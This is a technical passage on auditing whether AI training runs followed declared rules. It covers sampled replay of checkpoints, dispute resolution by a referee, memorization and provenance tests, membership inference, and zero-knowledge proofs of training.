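Accuracy here is an F1 score, which combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected. A perfect verifier scores 1, and a verifier that rejected every run in this experiment would score 0.40.

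| Result of both layers together | Particle classifier | Cat and dog classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected | 0 percent | 4.4 percent | 0 percent |
| Runs with flipped signs or corrupted data accepted | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Runs with 10 percent fabricated accepted | 37.8 percent | 46.7 percent | 31.1 percent |
| Runs with 30 percent fabricated accepted | 2.2 percent | 4.4 percent | 2.2 percent |
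| Runs with 50 percent fabricated accepted | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The spot-check alone did as well as both layers together for two of the model types, and slightly better for the cat and dog classifier, where the effective-signal check added false alarms. Flipped signs and corrupted data affect every step, so replaying any 10 segments reveals them. The formula predicts that at most 35, 3 and 0.1 percent of fabricated runs will pass at the three levels, which roughly matches the results.

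The largest departure came from the cat and dog classifier, for which 22 of 45 runs with 10 percent fabricated passed the spot-check. In 21 of them, none of the 10 draws landed on a fabricated segment, which is more often than expected by chance. In the other run, the verifier drew the segment in which the scientist had stopped training after 35 of 50 steps, and the remaining error was within that verifier's unusually loose tolerance.

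The gradient statistics were useful against some kinds of cheating. If a scientist flips each sign with probability s, the average gradient is multiplied by 1 − 2s while the mean of the squares stays the same, so η is multiplied by (1 − 2s)². Flipping 10 percent of the signs therefore reduces η to 64 percent of its original value, and flipping 30 percent reduces it to 16 percent. The check rejected every run with 30 or 50 percent of the signs flipped but missed most runs with 10 percent flipped.

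Statistics alone did not separate fabricated runs from honest ones. The forger had copied figures from the genuine part of the run and added a little noise. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, each of three detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Changing the detection threshold can't fix this. The scientist also supplies the statistics, so a cheater could submit figures from a separate honest run.

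Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier had to train a full reference model. The spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. An auditor who has another way to set the tolerance, or who can require bitwise reproducible training, would avoid most of the computation. Drawing segments after each epoch reduced checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

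The results are weak evidence of how often such an audit would wrongly reject a frontier training run. Llama 3.1 405B has about 810,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the experiment. The models with about 300,000 weights took between 6 and 25 seconds to train on one H100, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The tolerance and the false alarm rate depend on the size of the model, although the sampling formula doesn't.

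The experiment also left out parts of the audit that matter against a capable opponent. The researchers drew the segments at the start of each run and didn't build the ledger. They tested only one way of fabricating a run, and they didn't test a forger who tried to pass the replay. Their protocol doesn't yet require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a scientist could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. Comparing the hashes where segments meet would prevent this with almost no extra work.

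### Settling a disagreement with a referee

Sampling works when only the developer has run the training. If a second party repeats the whole run, even one false step will make the two final hashes differ. The auditor must then find out who made the mistake without a third complete run. "Refereed delegation", which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary computer programs, solves this by narrowing the disagreement until a referee with very little computing power can settle it.

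Suppose the auditor repeats segments 601 to 1,000 and gets a different final model. With 100 steps per segment, the two parties agree on the state at step 60,000 and disagree at step 100,000. The referee asks both for their hash of the state at the midpoint, step 80,000. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later, so the referee asks about step 90,000. If those hashes differ, it began between 80,000 and 90,000. Each round halves the interval, and after 16 rounds the referee has found a single step that both parties started from the same state but ended in different states. A dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

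Arun and colleagues then narrow the dispute to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. Each party lists the operations in that step in an agreed order, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. There are three possibilities:

- The parties disagree about which operation comes next. The referee checks the agreed description of the model.
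- They disagree about an input. The referee traces it to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both accept.
- They agree on the operation and its inputs but not on the output. The referee recomputes that one operation and sees who is right.

Recomputing a single operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The hash of each checkpoint covers the list of operations that produced that checkpoint, so a party can't change its account of a step after the referee has selected that step.

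Binary search needs few messages, but it may require a lot of retraining. The parties normally save only some of their checkpoints, so they have to rerun part of the training to obtain the missing hashes. If they saved only the midpoint at each stage, they would have to rerun 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … of the training, which approaches the whole run. Arun and colleagues instead have them save N checkpoints at each stage and send all N hashes at once. The parties then rerun only

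1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the training, or about 5 percent for N = 20 and 1 percent for N = 100. With N = 100, three rounds are enough for a million steps. The price is storage, which for the weights of a model with 8 billion of them rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The method assumes that at least one party trained honestly. If both cheated in the same way, their hashes match and no dispute arises. If they cheated differently, the referee exposes one but may accept the other's false result. Two companies that share an owner or a data center are therefore a poor choice. Honest parties must also produce exactly the same bits, or the referee would find a "first difference" caused only by rounding. The developer must be willing to share the full data, code and weights.

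Two complete runs take at least twice as much computation as one. In the example, the auditor's repeat of the later training would add 40 percent of the original computation, compared with 5.9 percent for replaying 59 sampled segments. The extra computation may be justified when a single segment is enough to break the rule. An auditor who samples can also use the method within one segment. If segment 742 fails its replay and the developer disputes the result, seven rounds are enough to find the step where their calculations diverge, and the referee doesn't need to see the rest of the run.

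The search can start at a certified checkpoint because it needs only a state that both parties accept. Arun and colleagues give the referee the hash of a starting checkpoint, which doesn't have to be the beginning of training. In the example run, the referee would use the hash of the full training state recorded in the certificate for checkpoint 600. If one party restored the optimizer values and the other set them to zero, they would disagree before the first step, and the referee would have to settle the dispute by comparing both states with the certificate.

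## Statistical tests on checkpoints without retraining

An auditor who replays 59 of the 400 later segments leaves 341 unexamined. Checks that don't repeat any training take far less compute per segment, so the auditor can apply them to all 400. Some need only forward passes, in which the auditor runs a saved model on a text and records the loss without computing a gradient. Others compare the weights of two checkpoints. Both kinds need only the saved weights, so the auditor can still run them if the developer has deleted the optimizer values that a replay needs. The auditor also calculates the figures itself, whereas the gradient statistics in *SciCheck* come from the party under audit.

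### Measuring what a checkpoint remembers

A model usually has a lower loss on texts from its training data than on similar texts from elsewhere. Choi and colleagues use this difference to define how strongly a set of weights W memorizes a data point d:

M(d, W) = (average loss on the validation set) − (loss on d)

The validation set consists of examples that the developer keeps out of training. In their scheme, the seed derived from the data set also determines which examples these are, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. The memorization delta is the change in M over one segment:

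Δ(d, i) = M(d, W(i)) − M(d, W(i−1))

Suppose a document from segment 742 has a loss of 3.15 at checkpoint 741, where the average validation loss is 3.10. Its memorization is −0.05, which means only that it is slightly harder to predict than average. At checkpoint 742, its loss is 2.99 and the validation average is 3.09, so its memorization is 0.10 and the delta is 0.15. The document's loss fell by 0.16, but 0.01 of that was general improvement, which the subtraction removes. A document from segment 900 would have a delta near zero between these checkpoints, because the run hasn't trained on it yet.

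The most recent segment normally shows the largest effect. Each step fits the weights to the current batch, and later steps gradually undo what was specific to that batch. Memorization of a segment's data therefore tends to peak at the checkpoint that ends the segment and then decline.

An auditor can arrange this in a grid, with a row for each segment's data and a column for each checkpoint. If the record is accurate, the highest value in each row should be on the diagonal, which pairs each segment's data with the checkpoint it helped produce.

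### The experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on a collection of web pages. The run had 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 and covered about 8.8 billion tokens, slightly less than one pass through the data. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, released the exact order of the training data.

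The diagonal appeared in all the models and was clearer in the larger ones. In the smallest, it faded toward the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The deltas for a segment's own data then largely overlapped with those for validation data. In the model with 1 billion weights, the diagonal was still clear at the last few checkpoints.

The tests use a random 1 percent of each segment's data. For each segment, the auditor needs the losses on that sample at the checkpoints before and after the segment, plus the losses on a validation sample and on a sample from the whole training set. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is

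4 × 1 percent × 1/3 ≈ 1.3 percent

of the original training. For the 400 later segments of the example run, the tests would cost 1.3 percent of the later training, compared with 14.75 percent for replaying 59 segments.

To test the claimed data order, the auditor finds the median delta in a random sample of all the training data. If the data listed for segment 742 were unrelated to checkpoint 742, each listed text would have a 50 percent chance of a delta above that median. Suppose the auditor tests 100 of the listed texts and 65 have deltas above the median. With unrelated data, 65 or more would do so only about 0.2 percent of the time, so the checkpoint very probably reflects the listed data.

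The auditor can also pool weak results from many segments. If the auditor tests ten texts from each of the 400 segments, about 2,000 of the 4,000 would be above the median by chance alone. A count of 2,200 would be more than six standard deviations higher than that.

A developer could still have skipped some of the texts it listed. To limit how many, Choi and colleagues look at texts with unusually low deltas:

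λ = (share of the segment's texts below a low cutoff) / (share of validation texts below it)

Suppose the cutoff is the 10th percentile of the validation deltas, so 10 percent of validation texts fall below it. In an honest segment, perhaps 1 percent of the listed texts do, which gives a λ of 0.1. If the developer skipped half of the listed texts, the skipped texts behave like validation texts, so the share below the cutoff rises to 0.5 × 1 percent + 0.5 × 10 percent, or 5.5 percent, and λ rises to 0.55.

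Apart from sampling error, λ is never smaller than the fraction skipped, so a value of 0.1 means that at most about 10 percent was skipped. A high value is a reason to replay the segment but does not by itself prove an omission.

### Which tests caught which false records

Choi and colleagues combined these tests with two simpler checks from the proof-of-learning literature. The weight-change check looks for the jumps between successive checkpoints described earlier. The other looks for sudden changes in average validation loss across checkpoints. The table gives the results for the simulated false records.

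| False record | Flagged by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Weight-change check; memorization of older segments, which stops abruptly at the join | Possibly a memorization test of the latest segment alone |
| Interpolated checkpoints, calculated from other checkpoints instead of trained | Memorization test | Validation-loss curve, and possibly the weight-change check |
| Omitted data | λ, for omissions as small as 5 percent on GPT-2 | λ on the smallest Pythia model, where it was high even for honest segments |
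| Undeclared added data | Replay; weight-change check if the additions are in only a few segments | Memorization test |

The memorization test can't detect added data because the auditor can measure the loss only on texts it has. In the GPT-2 experiments, the researchers chose one segment and added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent code. The memorization results looked the same as for an honest run. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and a replay on the declared data ended noticeably farther from the recorded checkpoint than honest repeats did. On the smallest Pythia model, replay also detected an addition of about 3 percent.

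If the developer adds data to every segment, no single segment stands out in the weight-change plot, but any segment the auditor picks at random will contain added data. The plot can also miss a modest addition to a few segments, so Choi and colleagues can't yet use it to detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors. An auditor worried about a single banned batch among 400 segments therefore still needs the 380 replays calculated earlier.

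There is little evidence on larger models. The closest thing to a replication appears to be in *OVIG*, where a version of the memorization test, run on a model with 4 billion weights, did not restrict small, targeted manipulations of the training updates.

### How quickly the traces fade

The effect of a segment fades gradually, so the weights at checkpoint 600 should still contain traces of earlier segments. An auditor who has the old data list but none of the old checkpoints can look for these traces.

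In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how long such traces last. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and repeated a late stage of its training that covers 50 billion tokens in 23,852 updates. They inserted 7,814 documents into this stage, mostly once each, choosing each document at random from a pair matched for source, length and difficulty. The institute's own run used the same data in the same order, except where the inserted documents replaced the original text, so it showed what the model would have been like without them.

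The effect of a document fell to 68 percent of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. The actual decline was larger, because the first measurement came on average 495 updates after the model had processed the document. If effects faded at the same rate in the example run, which has 100 steps per segment, checkpoint 600 would retain at most about 39 percent of the effect of segment 550 and 19 percent of the effect of segment 460.

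An auditor can't tell from a single checkpoint when the model processed a text, though. Documents from the first 4,000 updates had an average peak effect of 0.0843 nats per token (nats are the units of the loss) and kept 21 percent of it to the end of the stage. Documents from after update 20,000 peaked at 0.0217 but kept 82 percent, so about 0.018 nats per token remained in both cases. The learning rate fell throughout the stage, so early documents moved the weights further, which almost exactly made up for the longer time their effect had to fade.

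With other learning-rate schedules, the data a model remembers best may come from well before the end of training. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured finished models' losses on their own training batches and plotted them in training order. They produced 600 such curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. The loss was lowest on data from slightly before the end of training when the learning rate declined steadily to zero, but on data from before the drop when the rate fell to 1 percent of its maximum after 70 percent of the steps.

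An auditor who expected the final weights to favor segment 1,000 might therefore suspect an honest developer. The memorization delta avoids this mistake because it compares the same texts at two checkpoints, but it also shrinks when the learning rate is low. Bergsma and colleagues can predict the shape of the curve from the optimizer settings and learning-rate schedule. An auditor could in principle make this prediction from the declared settings and check whether the finished model fits it.

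Traces of older segments are evidence that the listed data was used in training, but they provide almost no evidence about whether unlisted data was used too. Liu and Sharma note that statistical methods usually establish only that a developer used certain data, not that it avoided other data. The traces therefore can't replace the earlier certificate for the claim "no batch came from source X".

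It can also be hard to tell which part of a run a trace comes from. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested two image generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v1.5, where v1.5 continued v1.4's training on the same data. The test identified 36 memorized images in v1.4 and 35 in v1.5, with 32 in common. This overlap doesn't show whether v1.5 memorized the shared images during its own training or inherited them with the weights. In the example run, the auditor can test checkpoint 600 as well as the finished model. An unusually low loss on a text from source X already at checkpoint 600 casts doubt on the certificate.

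### Testing whether one model descends from another

Sometimes the developer has kept only the finished weights, so the auditor has no intermediate checkpoints to compare. The auditor can still test whether the finished model is related to checkpoint 600 or to another model the developer didn't declare.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, base such a test on the hidden units, the numbered positions inside each layer that hold intermediate values. The numbering is arbitrary, because swapping units 1 and 2 along with all their connections doesn't change the network's outputs. So if two models began from separate random weights, there is no reason for unit 17 of one to resemble unit 17 of the other. Fine-tuning normally preserves the numbering.

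The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairs follow the original numbering. If there were only five units, all five would match by chance once in 120 cases, but with thousands of units, even a partial match is extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. The test gives an exact p-value, which is the probability that independent models would match at least this closely, and it is valid whatever data either model trained on.

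Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2, which gave 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, or 37.5 percent of the original amount. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Llama 2.

A developer can defeat this version by renumbering the units after training. A second version aligns the units of the two models before comparing them, so it also works when their architectures differ. It doesn't give exact p-values, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of independent models. The researchers used it to work out which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to build two smaller models.

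These tests detect only inherited weights. Two models count as independent if they began from different random weights, even if they trained on identical data or one learned from the other's outputs. A match also doesn't show whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. If the finished model matches checkpoint 600, it may continue from that checkpoint or from checkpoint 500 by another route. The match gives no information about the data used in between.

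Another type of test uses the order of the training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, run the suspect model on texts from a known training run and check whether it assigns higher probabilities to texts that appeared later in that run. If the original developer shuffled the data randomly and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation between probability and position should be due to chance. This again gives an exact p-value.

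The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but the auditor can use very many texts. The size of a correlation in standard deviations is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of texts. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard deviation with 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, and about ten with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10^−8 in all but six cases. In one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens, and in a later version after 2.3 trillion.

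This test could help an auditor who has only the weights and a data list. For example, according to its documentation, a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights was trained on a version of the data set without duplicates, but the test indicated that it was trained on the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

In the example run, the auditor could compare the finished model with the lists for both the first 600 segments and the last 400. The training order has to be one that the developer couldn't choose after training, such as the order set by the dataset-derived seed. A low p-value would show that the model depends on that order, but it wouldn't rule out undeclared data.

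The training order may also be detectable from the network's internal values. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned in six stages. When researchers averaged the model's internal values for test prompts about each stage's material, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. This suggests another source of evidence when only the weights remain, but six separate stages of fine-tuning are much easier to tell apart than 400 segments drawn from the same shuffled data.

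### Why single documents are hard to identify

Auditors often have a narrower question, such as whether the developer trained on a particular document. Membership inference tests try to answer it from the model alone. The better ones compare the model's loss on the document with the loss of reference models that trained without it, since some documents are easy to predict even without training on them.

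The average accuracy of a membership inference test is a poor guide to whether it can support an accusation. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should instead report the share of training documents a test detects at a very low false alarm rate, such as 0.1 percent. Most earlier methods did badly by this standard.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, checked whether the weak results were due to weak methods. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to 1 billion weights. They measured the AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through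 their data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest. It rose to 0.744 for a small model trained with two passes through half as much data.

Banaei and colleagues had an even better comparison model, the twin run that differed only in the inserted documents and their effects. The table shows how much the test depends on the comparison model. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a whole collection, with a 5 percent false alarm rate.

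| Comparison model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 at best | Not reported |
| The checkpoint before the stage began | 0.603 | 87 |
| A separate run with the same recipe and data but another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The twin run | 0.767 | 13 |

The second row applies to an auditor who starts from checkpoint 600. For the third row to apply, the auditor would have to repeat the later training, which these tests are meant to avoid.

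Even with the twin, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of outside documents caught only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Suppose an auditor screens 100,000 documents and the developer used 200 of them. The test flags about 8 of the 200 and about 998 of the others, so more than 99 percent of the flagged documents are false alarms.

Some documents are easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the twin comparison detected 52 percent of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Inserting a document more than once also makes it easier to detect. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6 percent after one insertion to 41 percent after four and 79 percent after eight, though each figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

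Evidence about a collection is much stronger than evidence about a single document because the random variation between documents averages out. But the auditor needs similar documents that the model didn't train on for comparison. In the OLMo experiment, even papers that the researchers never inserted became easier for the model to predict, by 0.0421 nats per token, because it had trained on other papers. The inserted papers improved by only 0.0232 nats per token more than that. An auditor without matched papers could easily mistake training on the same subject for training on a particular source.

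Similar texts cause the same problem for single documents. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag close neighbors of training examples. They describe how a developer in court could use this to discredit an auditor who claims to have identified an exact training example.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that evidence from these attacks is generally unsound, because nobody can establish the false alarm rate without knowing how the same model would have behaved on a document if it had not been trained on it. The paper allows three exceptions: randomly chosen marker strings called canaries, watermarked data, and text that someone can extract from the model.

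A canary lets its owner test whether a model trained on a document by comparing the model's loss on the planted string with its loss on strings that could have been planted instead. Suppose a publisher randomly picks one of 1,000 random strings and puts it in a document before the developer collects it. A model that never trained on the document has a one in 1,000 chance of having a lower loss on that string than on the other 999. The publisher has to plant the string in advance, so an auditor who learns of a new rule at checkpoint 600 can't use this method for documents already collected without a canary.

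## Cryptographic proofs that carry over from one checkpoint to the next

Sampled replays and statistical tests always leave some chance that a violation went undetected, and an auditor who starts at checkpoint 600 inherits that chance from the earlier audit. A cryptographic proof of computation could nearly eliminate it. The developer produces the proof along with the result, and anyone can check it in far less time than the computation took. Nobody knows a feasible way to produce a valid proof of a false result. The proof is called zero-knowledge if it also reveals nothing about the private inputs, which in training are the weights and the data.

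### One proof for the whole chain

With a separate proof for every segment, an auditor would have 1,000 of them to collect and check. Valiant (2008), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation or Proofs of Knowledge Imply Time/Space Efficiency*, showed how a single proof can take their place, with the developer updating it as the computation goes on. Write S(k) for the training state at checkpoint k and π(k) for the proof at that point. In the example run, the method would work like this:

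1. After segment 1, the developer computes π(1), a proof that the recorded batches lead from S(0) to S(1).
2. After segment 2, the developer computes π(2), a proof that segment 2 leads correctly from S(1) to S(2) and that π(1) is a valid proof for S(1).
3. The developer continues in the same way, so π(k) always covers segment k and the validity of π(k−1).

One proof can show that another is valid because checking a proof is a short computation. The developer includes this check in the computation that the new proof covers. The check takes about as long at segment 1,000 as at segment 2, so the proofs don't grow as the run gets longer.

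The auditor checks only π(1,000), using the hashes of the first and last states. If it is valid, segment 1,000 is correct and π(999) was valid. That means segment 999 is correct and π(998) was valid, and so on back to S(0). A developer that falsified segment 742 couldn't compute a valid π(742), so it couldn't compute π(743) or any later proof. The 59 random replays from the earlier example would catch that segment only 14.75 percent of the time.

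The developer doesn't have to hold the whole history in memory. In Valiant's construction, proving time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the computation, and the memory needed depends on how much memory the original computation uses.

### What a proof at checkpoint 600 would change

If the certificate for checkpoint 600 were a valid proof π(600), the new auditor could check it directly, without the previous auditor's working papers. This is the strongest basis for accepting an earlier checkpoint, because accepting the claim P(600) would no longer depend on how competent the previous auditor was or how many segments it replayed. The developer could then extend π(600) to π(601), and so on, to end with one proof for all 1,000 segments.

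Starting a chain of proofs later doesn't extend this advantage to segments already audited by replay. If the developer started a chain at checkpoint 600, π(1,000) would cover only segments 601 to 1,000, and the first 600 would keep the miss rate of the replay audit.

Even a complete chain depends on the proof system being sound, meaning that nobody can feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement. Many recursive constructions need stronger mathematical assumptions for this than an ordinary hash function does. A bug in the checking program could also let a forged proof through. If the program accepted one at segment 350, the developer could continue the chain from there with valid proofs.

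The proof must also tie S(0) to something the auditor can check, such as random weights generated from a public seed. Otherwise, the developer could secretly train S(0) on data from source X, and π(1,000) would still be valid as long as every later step was correct.

Finally, somebody has to write the statement to be proved correctly. If it covers the weights but omits the optimizer values, the developer can choose new ones at every checkpoint. If it requires only that each batch come from the committed data set, the proof remains valid even if that data set includes source X. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such methods can guarantee that an output came from a given program and input, but not that the program does what people wanted or that the input data are true.

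### Proofs of training from 2023 to 2026

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel et al., 2023) defines what a proof of training should establish. The developer commits to a model and a data set, then proves that running a stated training algorithm on the committed data produces the committed model. The auditor sees the two commitments, the algorithm's settings and the proof.

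They tested this on logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. The 4 GB data set had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about 1 second. Proving took about 70 minutes, with 3,690 seconds for checks on the data and 518 seconds for the training itself. Verifying the proof took less than half a minute. They estimated the complete proof at under 350 MB, including a preparatory phase whose running time they didn't measure.

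Keeping the proofs about the data separate from the proof of training helps with later audits. The developer can reuse the data checks for another model trained on the same data, and an auditor can ask for new proofs about the committed data set, such as a proof that it contains certain examples. If a regulator banned source Z a year after checkpoint 600, a developer that had kept its data could try to prove that the committed set contained nothing from Z, without repeating the proof of training. Someone would first have to define "from Z" precisely enough for a program to test it.

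Neural networks are much harder because the proof has to include the backward pass. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) combined a proof of each gradient-descent step with incrementally verifiable computation. According to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT*, the resulting system, Kaizen, handled VGG-11, an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. Each training step took about 18 minutes: 882 seconds to prove and 218 seconds for commitments. The proof was 1.63 MB and took 130 milliseconds to check.

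The example run has 100 steps per segment, so the later training contains 40,000 steps. Proving them at 18 minutes each would take about 510 days, even for a network with 1/40,000 as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. The auditor could check the result in a fraction of a second.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, so the developer commits to the original weights once and proves only the updates to the added matrices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the existing systems and measures several of them. One of these, VeriLoRA, proves a fine-tuning step for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps could therefore take almost three days to prove.

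The proof must account for the intermediate values as well as the weights, and those values take up much of the computing resources it needs. Xia and colleagues report that one step for a model with 7 billion weights allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The step fits on an 80 GB chip only because the system processes one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) combines the proofs of single steps into one certificate for the entire fine-tuning run, starting from a public model. The reported times are 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step and less than 200 milliseconds to check the final certificate, which is 4 to 6 MB. An auditor would want this structure for later training from a certified checkpoint. However, the speed is hard to interpret because the review by Xia and colleagues lists the model's size as not reported.

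### Proving what a model does, but not how it was trained

A developer can avoid proving any training steps if the auditor only wants to know how the finished model performs. The *zkLLMPoT* protocol described earlier proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated loss on the auditor's texts. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for one text of 512 tokens. It takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, and checking takes less than half a second. These figures are sums of separate measurements on synthetic numbers and don't come from complete proofs for real models.

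The method is fast, but its proof doesn't show how the model was trained. If two developers reach the same loss on the auditor's texts, one with approved data and the other with help from source X, both can prove the result, and so can a company that downloaded the model from somebody else. The method is suitable for a claim about ability, for which the auditor has to test the finished model anyway, but it can't establish that training from checkpoint 600 followed the rules.

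Proving losses could still help with the statistical tests. The auditor may test a single text whose unusually low loss would suggest memorization. The developer could prove the losses of 100 texts at checkpoints 741 and 742, and the auditor could then calculate how much the model memorized between them without receiving any weights. At the speeds above, the proofs would take about two to three hours for a model with 1.5 billion weights, plus the time for the commitments. The proof uses an integer version of the weights, so the rounding error would have to stay well below the small differences in loss that such tests measure.

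*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) also avoids verifying the whole training process. Its proof concerns how close the finished weights are to the optimum. An auditor can't use that to reconstruct the order of the batches or to rule out secret training on other data along the way, so this method too leaves the training history unverified.

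### Why rounding is hard to prove

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, for example the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results wrapping around at p. If p is 13, then 9 + 8 = 4. This arithmetic is exact, and the order of additions never changes the result. A GPU rounds after each operation, so the order can change the result, and a proof has to account for this difference.

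Most systems convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. At a scale of 100, 1.37 becomes 137 and 2.45 becomes 245. Their product is 33,565 at a scale of 10,000, so the developer has to divide it by 100 and round to 336 to return to the original scale. The proof needs extra equations each time this happens, because a field has only addition and multiplication. Computing with larger numbers is also slower. Training that took Garg and colleagues one second took 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that their proof required, not counting the time to produce the proof.

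Fixed-point training also ends at different weights from ordinary GPU training, so the hashes won't match, and a proof of fixed-point training can't certify a checkpoint that the developer produced in the usual way. The developer would have to release the fixed-point model instead. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent. A developer competing over small improvements would probably object to that increase.

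The alternative is to prove the rounding itself. The program splits each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and digits, treats these as whole numbers, and checks that the result follows the rounding rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition, though it could take from 50 to 150.

Rounding also rules out a very efficient shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. If C is the correct product of matrices A and B, multiplying any vector r by B and then by A must give the same answer as multiplying it by C. For example, with the rows of each matrix separated by semicolons:

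A = (1, 2; 3, 4), B = (5, 6; 7, 8), C = (19, 22; 43, 50), r = (1, 2)

A · (B · r) = A · (17, 23) = (63, 143)

C · r = (63, 143)

If the developer had claimed 23 instead of 22 in C, the second calculation would begin with 65 and expose the error. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this check needs over 5,000 times fewer multiplications than recomputing the product. But with floating-point numbers, the two calculations round at different places, so even a correct C usually fails the check.

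Recent theoretical work tries to recover such shortcuts by allowing small errors. A common tool for proving matrix products is sum-check, in which the auditor verifies a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds of random questions. Bitan and colleagues adapted it to approximate numbers in work published at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, extend the result from single sums to whole circuits of additions and multiplications. Let y be the claimed output and C(x) the exact one. The method has two thresholds:

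- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the auditor accepts an honest proof.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the auditor rejects with high probability, whatever the developer does.

Each round must tolerate some rounding error, so a dishonest developer could shrink a large error slightly in every round until it passed. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances backward from the input, so that an output error larger than Δ very probably remains too large at every later check. In their analysis, the number of digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit, so a training run, which is a very deep circuit, would need many digits.

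These results are mathematical and don't yet include a system for training. Their guarantee covers the exact, unrounded result, whereas an auditor wants to check the rounded checkpoint that the developer's chips produced. If the auditor applied the method to each segment separately, the permitted errors could add up over 400 segments, as they can when replay allows a tolerance.

### The June 2026 protocol for large training runs

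Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the GPU's actual rounded arithmetic, checking only random samples of it to limit the computation needed. Their proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and proves it ran correctly. The developer's GPUs do the training calculations, and the program in the virtual machine checks selected results against the hashes the developer published during training.

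The starting proof ties the committed plan to a real calculation. After the developer commits to its data set, initial weights and training specification, the auditor picks random examples from the data set. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that the examples belong to the set and that the step followed the specification. It can't prepare this proof in advance because it doesn't know which examples the auditor will pick. For a later audit, the developer could presumably do the same from checkpoint 600 if the commitment also covered the optimizer values.

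During or after training, the auditor can ask for a step proof by naming a step, a table of intermediate values from that step, and some random entries in the table. The developer loads the weights for that step, repeats the step on its GPUs, and gives the values to the virtual machine as private inputs. The program confirms that these values match the published hashes, then recalculates each chosen entry using the GPU's rounding rules.

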